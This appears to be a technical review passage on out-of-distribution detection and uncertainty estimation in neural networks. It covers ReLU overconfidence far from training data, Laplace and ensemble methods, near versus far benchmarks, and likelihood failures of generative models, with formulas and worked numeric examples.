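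The centre of the foreign group was farther from the reference data than that of the ordinary texts, but the foreign texts were more tightly clustered. A group's average squared distance from the reference centre is the squared distance between the two centres plus the group's variance around its own centre. Suppose familiar texts are normally distributed along one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign texts with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The average squared distance is then 1 for familiar texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for foreign ones. Distance from 0 has an AUROC of about 0.41, while a score that increases along the feature reaches 0.67.

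To test this explanation, Saghir rescaled the foreign points around their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC for hate speech rose from 0.444 to 0.545. For spam, the foreign group had been more spread out, so the AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment helps explain the error but can't be used to fix it, because it requires knowing which texts are foreign. The reversal is not universal, since none of ten earlier evaluations scored clearly below chance and five scored clearly above it. The models were small, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters.

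A high score can also reflect something irrelevant. Another score, which Saghir adapted from a method for detecting invented statements, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When the comparison used equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each range of lengths, the AUROC fell to 0.530, so the score had apparently been measuring mostly length.

### Which differences tend to survive

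The representation is most likely to keep broad differences, such as a new source of images or a different kind of text, and differences that the encoder needed for some other distinction it learned. It is much more likely to lose detail too fine for the network's final resolution, or any property that never helped during training. Broad pretraining helps mainly by making more properties useful to the encoder. It helps less with a subtle abnormality that none of the training tasks required the encoder to detect.

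An engineer with some examples from outside the training data can check where a particular difference is lost by training a small classifier on the encoder's features to separate those examples from training data, then testing it on held-out data. If the classifier succeeds where the detector fails, as with the hate speech, the encoder has kept the difference but the detector's score misses it. If the classifier also fails, the engineer can try a more flexible classifier, the features of individual tokens or an earlier layer before concluding that the encoder has discarded the difference.

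## Why predictions can grow more confident far from the training data

Even if an encoder preserves the information that distinguishes a new input from the training data, the classifier head still has to turn the features into probabilities. In a very common type of network, these probabilities eventually become less even, and the prediction more confident, as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

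### Logits that keep growing

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from such units and linear layers, including convolutional and residual ones. They prove that for almost any input *x* there is a class *k* such that

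$$p_k(\alpha x)\to 1\ \text{ as }\ \alpha\to\infty,\qquad p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\sum_{j}\exp f_j(x)}$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the softmax probability of class *k*, *f<sub>j</sub>* is the raw output, or logit, for class *j*, and the sum runs over all *K* classes. Multiplying the input by a large enough *α* therefore pushes the softmax confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

The proof relies on the fact that each unit is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). There are finitely many patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many regions. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. A ray from the origin through *x* must therefore cross its last boundary at some point and stay in one region from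 then on. In that region,

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k^{\top}x+a_k$$

where *v<sub>k</sub>* and *a<sub>k</sub>* are fixed. The class with the largest slope *v<sub>k</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*x* pulls away from the others at a constant rate, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability approaching 1.

The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

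Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the gap between their logits starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Its confidence is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. If all the training inputs lie within two units of the starting point, none of them support the last two figures, which come from extending a slope the classifier learned close to the data.

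Temperature scaling only shifts the overconfidence to greater distances. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the confidence at distance 20 to 0.73, but it returns to 0.99995 at distance 200. Spectral normalization can make the slopes smaller, but the gap between the logits still grows without limit as distance increases.

### A network that returns to an even split

Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial-basis network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs *x<sub>l</sub>*:

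$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}w_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Let *r* be the distance from *x* to the nearest training input. For two classes *j* and *k*, add up the absolute differences |*w<sub>jl</sub>* − *w<sub>kl</sub>*| over all the bumps, and let *A* be the largest such total for any pair. They prove that every class probability is within *ε* of 1/*K* whenever

$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

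For example, suppose there is one training input per class, at −2 and 2, with *γ* = 1 and a bump of height 5 for the matching class. Confidence is 0.993 at 2, 0.86 at 3 and 0.52 at 4. Here *A* is 10, so the theorem guarantees probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 for any input more than 2.16 units from both training inputs.

DUQ applies the same kind of function to learned features. If its encoder is a ReLU network, the features also follow a straight line far out along a ray, so they normally move away from every class centre. But if the encoder's features don't change in the direction of the ray, DUQ's confidence doesn't change either.

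### What happens within the range of real images

The ReLU theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. A laboratory value entered in the wrong unit may be a thousand times too large, but a pixel's brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, so claims about images need separate evidence.

They therefore took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the values back to the permitted range, which at a factor of 8.1 leaves about 88% of them at maximum brightness. The results were valid images, and the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

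As a remedy, they trained networks to be undecided about noise. The method resembles outlier exposure but generates its outliers, by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random and then smoothing the result. A stronger version also searches near each noise image *Z* for the variation *u* on which the network is most confident:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

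The first term is the usual classification loss, and *p<sub>k</sub>*(*u*) is the probability of class *k*. The search may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
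| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both remedies left accuracy on CIFAR-10 about the same or slightly better. Simple noise training reduced confidence on noise to the ideal 10%, but the search still found highly confident predictions near the noise images. The stronger version reduced confidence there too. Neither remedy affected confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data than noise does.

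The theorem still applies to the strongly trained networks because they are also ReLU networks. For CIFAR-10, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9, although none of those images had a confidence above 95% after clipping.

### Averaging over plausible classifier heads

An ordinary head uses one fitted set of weights, although the training data usually don't determine them exactly. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) use a Laplace approximation to average the prediction over many plausible sets of weights. They show that applying it to the last layer alone can limit confidence far from the training data.

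With two classes, the logit *a* is the weights multiplied by the features. If the weights follow a bell curve, *a* does too, with some mean *m* and variance *v*. The averaged probability is

$$p=\int\sigma(a)\,\mathcal{N}(a;m,v)\,da,\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

This integral has no simple formula, but replacing the sigmoid *σ*(*a*) with Φ(*λa*) gives a good approximation, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At zero, the sigmoid has slope 1/4 and Φ(*λa*) has slope *λ*/√(2π), so the slopes match when *λ* = √(π/8).

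Now Φ(*λa*) is the probability that a standard normal variable *Z* is below *λa*. Averaging over *a* gives the probability that *Z* − *λa* is negative. This difference is also normal, with mean −*λm* and variance 1 + *λ*²*v*, so

$$\int\Phi(\lambda a)\,\mathcal{N}(a;m,v)\,da=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2v}}\right)$$

Turning Φ back into a sigmoid with the same approximation gives

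$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The denominator is positive, so averaging never moves a prediction across 50%. The classifier gives the same answers as before, with less confidence.

Far along a ray, the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant, and so does the confidence. In the earlier example, suppose the standard deviation of the logit gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the same rate as its mean.

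| Distance | One set of weights | Averaged over weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.83 |

The approximation caps the average probability at *σ*(1/√(π/8)), or about 0.83. Far enough from the training data, each set of weights gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the average probability of a class is close to the share of sets that favour it. Calculated without the approximation, that share is about 0.84 here, so the approximate cap is slightly too low.

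So the remedy is only partial, because nothing forces the cap down to 50%. To bring it to 55%, the standard deviation would have to be about 4 per unit, eight times as large. It can also shrink as training data accumulate. If more data reduced it to 0.05, the cap would be 0.9999999 and practically useless. The general theorem has the same weakness:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p\;\le\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

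Here *p* is the confidence, *μ* is the mean of the last-layer weights, and *λ*<sub>min</sub>(*Σ*) is their variance in the direction where the data determine them best. A broader prior lowers the confidence on familiar inputs as well as distant ones. Kristiadi and colleagues choose the prior variance to favor accurate probabilities on familiar validation data and uncertain predictions on uniform noise.

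One test of last-layer averaging used the two CIFAR-10 classes that a classifier found hardest to tell apart as the familiar images, and noise images multiplied by 100 as the foreign inputs. The ordinary network was 96.3% confident on familiar images and 98.9% on the noise, so its AUROC for separating the two was only 0.113. Last-layer averaging reduced confidence to 76.4% on familiar images and 50.6% on the noise, and raised the AUROC to 0.995. The test favoured last-layer averaging because noise had also helped to set the prior.

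The theorem covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were mixed. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer averaging detected the noise perfectly. On MNIST it failed, with a confidence of 99.9% on the noise and an AUROC of 0.096. An approximation that covers every layer, which takes more computation, reduced that confidence to 55.6% and reached an AUROC of 0.973. When the task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from unscaled images of house numbers, last-layer averaging raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964, so reducing overconfidence far from the training data does not necessarily help much with real images.

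### When disagreement stops responding to distance

If each model in an ensemble becomes certain far from the data, the models can differ only in which class they predict. Ulmer and Cinà (*Know Your Limits*, 2020) prove a version of this for ensembles and other averages over ReLU classifiers. They increase one input coordinate without limit and assume that, once the input reaches each network's final linear region, every logit keeps changing with that coordinate. Four common uncertainty scores then approach fixed values: the largest averaged class probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information.

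The fixed value that the mutual information approaches far from the training data need not be zero. If four of five models predict disease and the fifth predicts health, it approaches 0.72 bits. If all five predict disease, it approaches zero. Moving the input ten times further away makes no difference in either case.

Predictions can grow more confident even while the models' logits spread apart. For example, three models might have logit gaps that grow by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 per unit of distance from the training data.

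| Distance | Spread of the logit gaps | Spread of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.0012 |

Each spread is a standard deviation across the three models. Their logit gaps differ ten times as much at distance 20, but all three probabilities are close to 1. Toure and Stephens (2026) give the general limit in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. A class probability with mean *μ* can have a variance of at most *μ*(1 − *μ*), however much the logits differ. An engineer who wants a signal that grows with distance should therefore measure the spread before softmax.

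Ulmer and Cinà illustrate their theorem with the two moons dataset. A single network, an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout all had open-ended areas of constant uncertainty far from the data. These areas were less obvious in an ensemble trained to encourage its members to differ. The theorem's assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to a coordinate axis, since the logits there need not all change with that coordinate. It failed at only about 6.3% of the plotted points for their single network.

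They conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because a score that levels off at a high value would still detect them. The theorem shows that distance from the training data does not guarantee a high score. Whether the models disagree far from the data depends on the slopes they learned near it, and those slopes may well all favour the same class.

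### An extra class that outgrows the others

Another remedy gives the classifier an additional output for unfamiliar inputs and makes its logit grow faster than the rest. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, define it as

$$f_{K+1}(x)=\sum_{j}w_j\,h_j(x)^2+b,\qquad w_j>0$$

where *h<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is the *j*-th feature. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, while this one grows with their squares. The confidence in a known class therefore cannot approach 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, the extra class almost always wins in the end.

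The extra class may overtake the known classes only at a large distance. Suppose the two known classes have logits of 0.25*d* and −0.25*d* at distance *d*, so the gap between them still grows by 0.5 per unit, and the extra class has a logit of 0.02*d*² − 3. At distance 10, the model is still 96% confident in the first class, so an input there would pass as familiar even though the theorem holds. At distance 20, the first class and the extra class are tied at 50%, and at distance 30 the extra class has 99.9%.

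Which inputs the model assigns to the extra class depends on training. Rashid and colleagues train the class on images from outside the main data set, much as in outlier exposure, and report strong results on both realistic images and distant inputs. Outlier exposure alone lowered confidence around a small artificial data set, but confidence rose again farther from the data.

They also point out that layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values for each input, prevents confidence from approaching 1 in this way. The logits after such a layer stay within fixed limits. SNGP's logits are also limited, because its random waves never exceed a fixed height. But limited logits can still produce very confident predictions. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives 99.995% confidence. Batch normalization does not limit the logits because it uses scales fixed during training, so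 an extreme input remains extreme.

### Predictions that drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions for real images and text tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data, which looks like the reverse of growing more confident. The constant was often close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that is 10% for each class.

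They measured how unfamiliar each test collection was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the predictions generally were to the constant. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, with changes such as added noise and sketches in place of photographs, and in both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks trained to predict a number together with its uncertainty predicted a larger variance on less familiar images. By contrast, the variance predicted by Detlefsen and colleagues' network did not grow properly outside the data, but that network had only one input.

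To find the cause, Kang and colleagues followed rotated digits and noisy photographs through the layers of two networks. In the later layers, the features of unfamiliar images lay more in directions that the weights barely respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The biases, constants added at each layer, then dominated the output. When the researchers set the signal entering a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

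In SwinV2-B, shorter features made foreign images look typical under the Mahalanobis distance. The same shrinkage helps a softmax classifier because it brings the logits closer together.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues increase the input's length without changing its direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly change its content and keep its length within the usual range. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1.

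A ReLU network without biases shows both effects. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies every logit by 10. Suppose a familiar image produces a logit gap of 5, and an unfamiliar image of the same size produces a gap of 0.5 because its features fit the weights poorly. Confidence falls from 99.3% on the familiar image to 62% on the unfamiliar one, as in the drift towards a constant. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's pixel values by 10 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%.

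The drift is also a trend in averages, and it is often incomplete. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table above was less confident on house numbers than on familiar photographs, but its average confidence of 0.800 was still far from 0.1. Kang and colleagues report that the pattern did not hold for images altered to mislead the network, and the altered noise in the table received an average confidence of 1.000.

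They also show how to make the constant prediction lead to a cautious decision. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining to answer scores 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. A network trained to predict these rewards should therefore tend to decline as its predictions approach the constant. In their tests, it declined more often as the images became less familiar, and it scored higher than an ordinary classifier that always had to answer. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary classifier decline whenever its confidence was below 80%, the point at which answering breaks even.

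### Does the last layer contain enough uncertainty?

Averaging over the last layer's weights takes little compute but ignores uncertainty about the encoder's weights. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a method that covers every layer. Both methods replace the trained network with an approximation that is linear in the weights they cover. They then make several copies, change the weights of each at random, and retrain the copies to match the original network's outputs on the training data. Differences between the copies' outputs on other inputs indicate what the training data left undetermined.

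In the last-layer version, retraining removes the random changes in directions where the training features vary appreciably. A logit's variance then depends on how far a new input's features extend in the remaining directions. If the features' components in those directions grow along a ray, the logit variance grows with the square of the distance. If the encoder gives the new input the same features as a training image, the variance stays near zero.

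Wilson and colleagues trained small networks on the two moons and on three separate clusters of points. With both methods, the variance was low near the data and rose away from it, as it did for SNGP. These tests provide little evidence about inputs far from the data, because the plots extended only one unit beyond the outermost training points. The researchers also chose the size of the random changes to make the effect visible.

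On real images, they measured how well mutual information separated correctly classified familiar images from foreign ones. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Familiar data | Foreign data | Last layer | Whole network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
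| ImageNet | Plants | 0.918 | 0.895 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method took 34 seconds, compared with 7 minutes and 36 seconds for the whole network. On ImageNet, it took about 11 hours, compared with about 22 hours for the whole network.

Wilson and colleagues found no practical difference in performance between the last-layer and whole-network methods, and suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. For these scores, though, the whole-network method did better in seven of the eight combinations of network and data they tested. Most of the gaps were small, but they exceeded 5% in LeNet, the smallest network. The last-layer method is a sensible default when computing time is short, provided that the encoder gives inputs from outside the training data distinct features. It is worth testing separately on extreme inputs,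 because the MNIST network stayed 99.9% confident on scaled noise.

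## Edges, gaps and near misses

An input far from the training data usually differs from it in so many ways that even a crude score can detect it. Softmax confidence is an exception, because it can grow with distance. Inputs at the edge of the data or in a gap differ from it much less and are harder to detect, and a score that works on distant inputs may be responding only to their distance.

### Red wine among white

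Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested this with wine data. They trained a range of methods on white wines only, to predict a numerical value from eleven measured properties such as pH and acidity. They then measured each method's epistemic uncertainty on 1,500 other white wines and 1,500 red ones.

Red wine as a whole is easy to detect. The Mahalanobis distance, computed directly from the eleven properties, had an AUROC of 0.982. To remove the advantage of distance, the researchers pooled the distances of all the wines, divided them into 20 ranges, and kept equal numbers of red and white wines from each range. On average, 134 wines of each colour remained, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.537.

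The experiment's design makes this fall inevitable, because distance cannot separate two groups that have the same distribution of distances. The AUROC of distance therefore has to be close to 0.5, and the small excess probably comes from differences within the ranges. The test can show whether the learned uncertainties contain any information besides distance.

| Score | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
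|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the ten nearest training wines | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP, in a version that also predicts noise | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Gaussian process on unconstrained learned features | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.960 | 0.639 |
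| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Most of them contain very little. Only the two ensembles clearly beat both distances on the matched wines, and even they score far below the classifier in the last row, which was trained on labelled red and white wines. Its score of 0.954 shows that the matched reds and whites still differ plainly. The reds have 1.8 standard deviations less sulphur dioxide, and higher pH and acidity. Their combination of properties is unusual, but they are no farther from the training data than the whites they are matched with.

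Wizgall and colleagues generated the values to be predicted from known random functions, which makes it possible to check whether an accurate epistemic uncertainty should be higher for such wines. In a third of the runs, the function came from a Gaussian process, so they could calculate the exact posterior variance. This variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the matched white ones and separated them with an AUROC of 0.643. In the same runs, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.645.

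Two inputs at the same distance from a training point can have different posterior variances because the function may change faster in one direction than in another. With a prior variance of 1 and a single training point, Ju's formula gives a variance of 0.63 one unit away in a direction where the function typically changes over a distance of 1, and 0.11 in a direction where it changes over a distance of 3.

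This result comes from one pair of wines with a small matched set, and the task is regression on eleven numbers, not image classification. It still shows how completely a score can depend on distance while its overall AUROC looks excellent.

### Detection at graded distances

*Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk, 2026) varies distance instead of removing it, using a model that designs engineering parts. An engineer specifies the desired performance, such as lift and drag, and the model generates a shape that should achieve it. The model generates a shape even when the request is impossible, so the engineer needs a warning.

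The model starts from random noise and the requested performance values. It is trained to gradually turn the noise into a design and the requested values into zeros. When the request is unfamiliar, the values usually don't reach zero, and the sum of their squares is the uncertainty score. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces these values anyway.

They sorted unfamiliar requests by distance from the nearest training request, measured as a share of the training data's range. The table gives the AUROC for four of their six tasks.

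| Task | Distance 2–8% | Distance 5–15% | Distance 15–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine combustor | 0.773 | 0.903 | 0.993 |
| Aircraft wing section | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| Test function with 12 design parameters | 0.823 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| Test function with 100 design parameters | 0.731 | 0.861 | 0.980 |

Detection improved with distance from the training data in all six tasks. The same score is almost perfect for remote requests but misranks about a quarter of the pairs when the unfamiliar requests lie just outside the data. The steepness of this decline varies a good deal, so a result on remote inputs does not predict the result on nearby ones.

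The test is cleaner than most because each request consists of three numbers, and distance between requests has an obvious meaning.

De Campos and colleagues ran a test similar to the one on the matched wines. They lowered the requested drag until its combination with lift was physically impossible, while keeping each value within its training range. Their score detected these requests with an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.826 for the disagreement among five models. The ensembles did best on the wines, so neither kind of score seems to have a general advantage on unfamiliar combinations.

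### Near and far images on current benchmarks

For images, researchers roughly label inputs as near or far instead of measuring their distance. Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods this way. When ImageNet was the familiar data, the near images came from NINCO and from SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen for being easy to confuse with ImageNet's. The far images were plants and animals from iNaturalist and photographs of textures. Each method used the measure of epistemic uncertainty proposed in its own paper. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

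| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The network was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The credal wrapper also starts from an ensemble, but it measures uncertainty from the range between the lowest and highest probabilities that the members assign to each class.

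On ImageNet, DDU's feature density beat the ordinary network on far images but did much worse on near ones. The ordinary network performed about equally well on both. An engineer who had tested only on far images would have chosen the wrong method for near ones. On CIFAR-10, DDU was better on both, so the weakness isn't inherent in feature density.

A different network shows the same reversal for nearest neighbours. *Vendi Novelty Scores* compares detectors on Swin-T, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an FPR95 of 87.4% on SSB-Hard for the nearest-neighbour distance and 80.9% for the largest class probability. On textures the order flips, with 39.7% for the distance and 60.9% for the probability. (These figures appear to follow a common benchmark, OpenOOD, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of foreign images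 instead. Lower is still better.)

The grades "near" and "far" only loosely match how hard a dataset is to detect. The paper's score had an FPR95 of 41.9% on NINCO, which counts as near, 42.9% on textures, which count as far, and 70.0% on SSB-Hard. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.898 for textures but only 0.637 for iNaturalist, although both are far. People assign these grades, and the encoder may arrange the images differently.

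Newer encoders have nearly solved some far tests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) detects foreign images with a vision-language model, which compares images with written descriptions. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.967 for textures and 0.842 for NINCO. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a CLIP encoder, it was 1.000 for handwritten digits and 0.918 for CIFAR-100. In 2021, an ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 0.921 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The encoders and their training differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that progress on near images has been much slower.

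*DUO* (2026) takes its score from a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in turn as the familiar data, and took the near images from the other CIFAR dataset and a third collection of small photographs. DUO's average AUROC was 0.835, compared with 0.794 for the next-best method.

The strictest near test takes both groups from one collection, so that they differ in content but not in camera, size or editing. Gillis and Spadon (*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, 2026) used five CIFAR-10 classes as familiar data and the other five as near OOD. They trained several heads on one frozen encoder, with a penalty that pushed them to differ. With their strongest encoder, disagreement between the heads had an AUROC of 0.881 for the five new classes and 0.946 for images of house numbers. With a weaker encoder, the figures were 0.858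 and 0.912.

### Confidence in the gap between two clusters

A gap in the training data poses a different problem from an edge because a model can interpolate between what it learned on either side. In the earlier example, the exact Gaussian process had training points at −1.5 and 1.5 and a variance of 0.79 halfway between them. Foong and colleagues asked in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) whether Bayesian neural networks are similarly uncertain in gaps.

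Such a network has a distribution over its weights, but the exact posterior usually cannot be computed. Mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation, gives each weight its own bell curve and treats the weights as independent. Foong and colleagues found that this method did well on standard regression data sets but could fail catastrophically when the test points lay between clusters of training points.

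Independence is the source of the trouble, as a network with three ReLU units shows. Let

$$f(x)=w_1\max(0,x+1)+w_2\max(0,x)+w_3\max(0,x-1)$$

and suppose all the training data lie at −1 and 1. If the weights change together in the proportions 1, −2 and 1, the output changes by nothing at −1, by 1 at 0, and by nothing at 1. The data cannot rule out such a change, so the exact posterior allows it and stays uncertain in the middle.

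With independent weights, the changes can't cancel. If *w*<sub>1</sub> has variance *v*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> has variance *v*<sub>2</sub>, the output has variance *v*<sub>1</sub> at 0, in the gap, and 4*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> at 1, where there is training data. If the approximation is nearly certain at 1, with a variance of 0.01 for example, *v*<sub>1</sub> can be at most 0.0025. The variance in the gap is then at most a quarter of the variance at the training data.

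Foong and colleagues proved a general version in a follow-up, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). For a mean-field network with one hidden layer, the variance at a point between two others cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those two. The theorem covers only regression and certain lines, such as those through the origin when the middle point is the closest of the three to the origin, so they also ran experiments with five-dimensional inputs and two randomly placed clusters. Both the mean-field method and Monte Carlo dropout often gave lower uncertainty between the clusters than at them.

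Adding depth solves the problem in principle, since Foong and colleagues also proved that sufficiently wide networks with more hidden layers can represent any pattern of means and variances. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) cites this as a reason for optimism and shows a mean-field network with three hidden layers whose uncertainty rises in a gap. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the rise was smaller than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but much more accurate way to sample the posterior. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, the deeper networks still underestimated the uncertainty between clusters.

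Training may not find a wide gap even when the approximation can represent one. Standard test sets rarely reveal this failure because their points come from the same places as the training points. An engineer can test for it by removing a middle range of some measurement from the training data and checking the uncertainty there.

### High density where almost nothing is sampled

In spaces with many dimensions, an input can have high density without resembling the training data. Modeling the density of the training data directly and flagging inputs where it is low can therefore miss unfamiliar inputs.

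A sample with 100 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, typically lies about 10 from the centre, give or take 0.7, because its squared length is the sum of 100 squares that average 1. The density is highest at the centre and is lower by a factor of *e*<sup>*r*²/2</sup> at a distance *r*, so it is about *e*<sup>50</sup>, or 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, times higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Yet the chance that a sample falls within 5 units of the centre is below one in ten trillion.

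The explanation is volume. The probability of landing at distance *r* is proportional to

$$r^{99}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

where the first factor comes from the size of the shell at that distance. A thin shell at distance 10 has 2<sup>99</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, times the volume of an equally thin one at distance 5. Its density is lower by a factor of only 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so nearly all the samples end up there. Researchers call the region where samples actually fall the typical set.

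A detector that flags low density would accept the centre as the most familiar input, and so would one based on the Mahalanobis distance to a single centre, which is zero there. Müller and Hein's detector failed in much the same way on blank images because their feature vectors are short.

Generative models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs. The same happens with other pairs of data sets, especially when the images from outside the training data are simpler. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes this finding by Nalisnick and colleagues, which made the problem widely known.

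A formula explains how this can happen even when the model is good. If *q* is the model's density and foreign inputs follow a distribution *p*, their average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;-\;H(p)$$

The KL term measures how badly the model fits the foreign inputs, and *H*(*p*) is their entropy, or how varied they are. Suppose that familiar inputs follow the 100-dimensional distribution above, the model has learned it perfectly, and foreign inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. The misfit lowers the foreign inputs' average log-likelihood by 31.8 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by 69.3 nats, so it is 37.5 nats higher than that of familiar inputs. The foreign inputs lie about 5 from the centre, where the model would practically never generate a sample. A score that flags distances far above or below 10 would separate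 the two groups almost perfectly.

Such a two-sided score doesn't fully solve the problem, because an input from outside the training data can still have a typical length. Researchers also disagree about how much of the failure the entropy explains. *Resultant* (2024) lists competing explanations, including the curvature that comes with some models' invertible design and the complexity of the images. Image complexity cannot explain failures between data sets of similar complexity.

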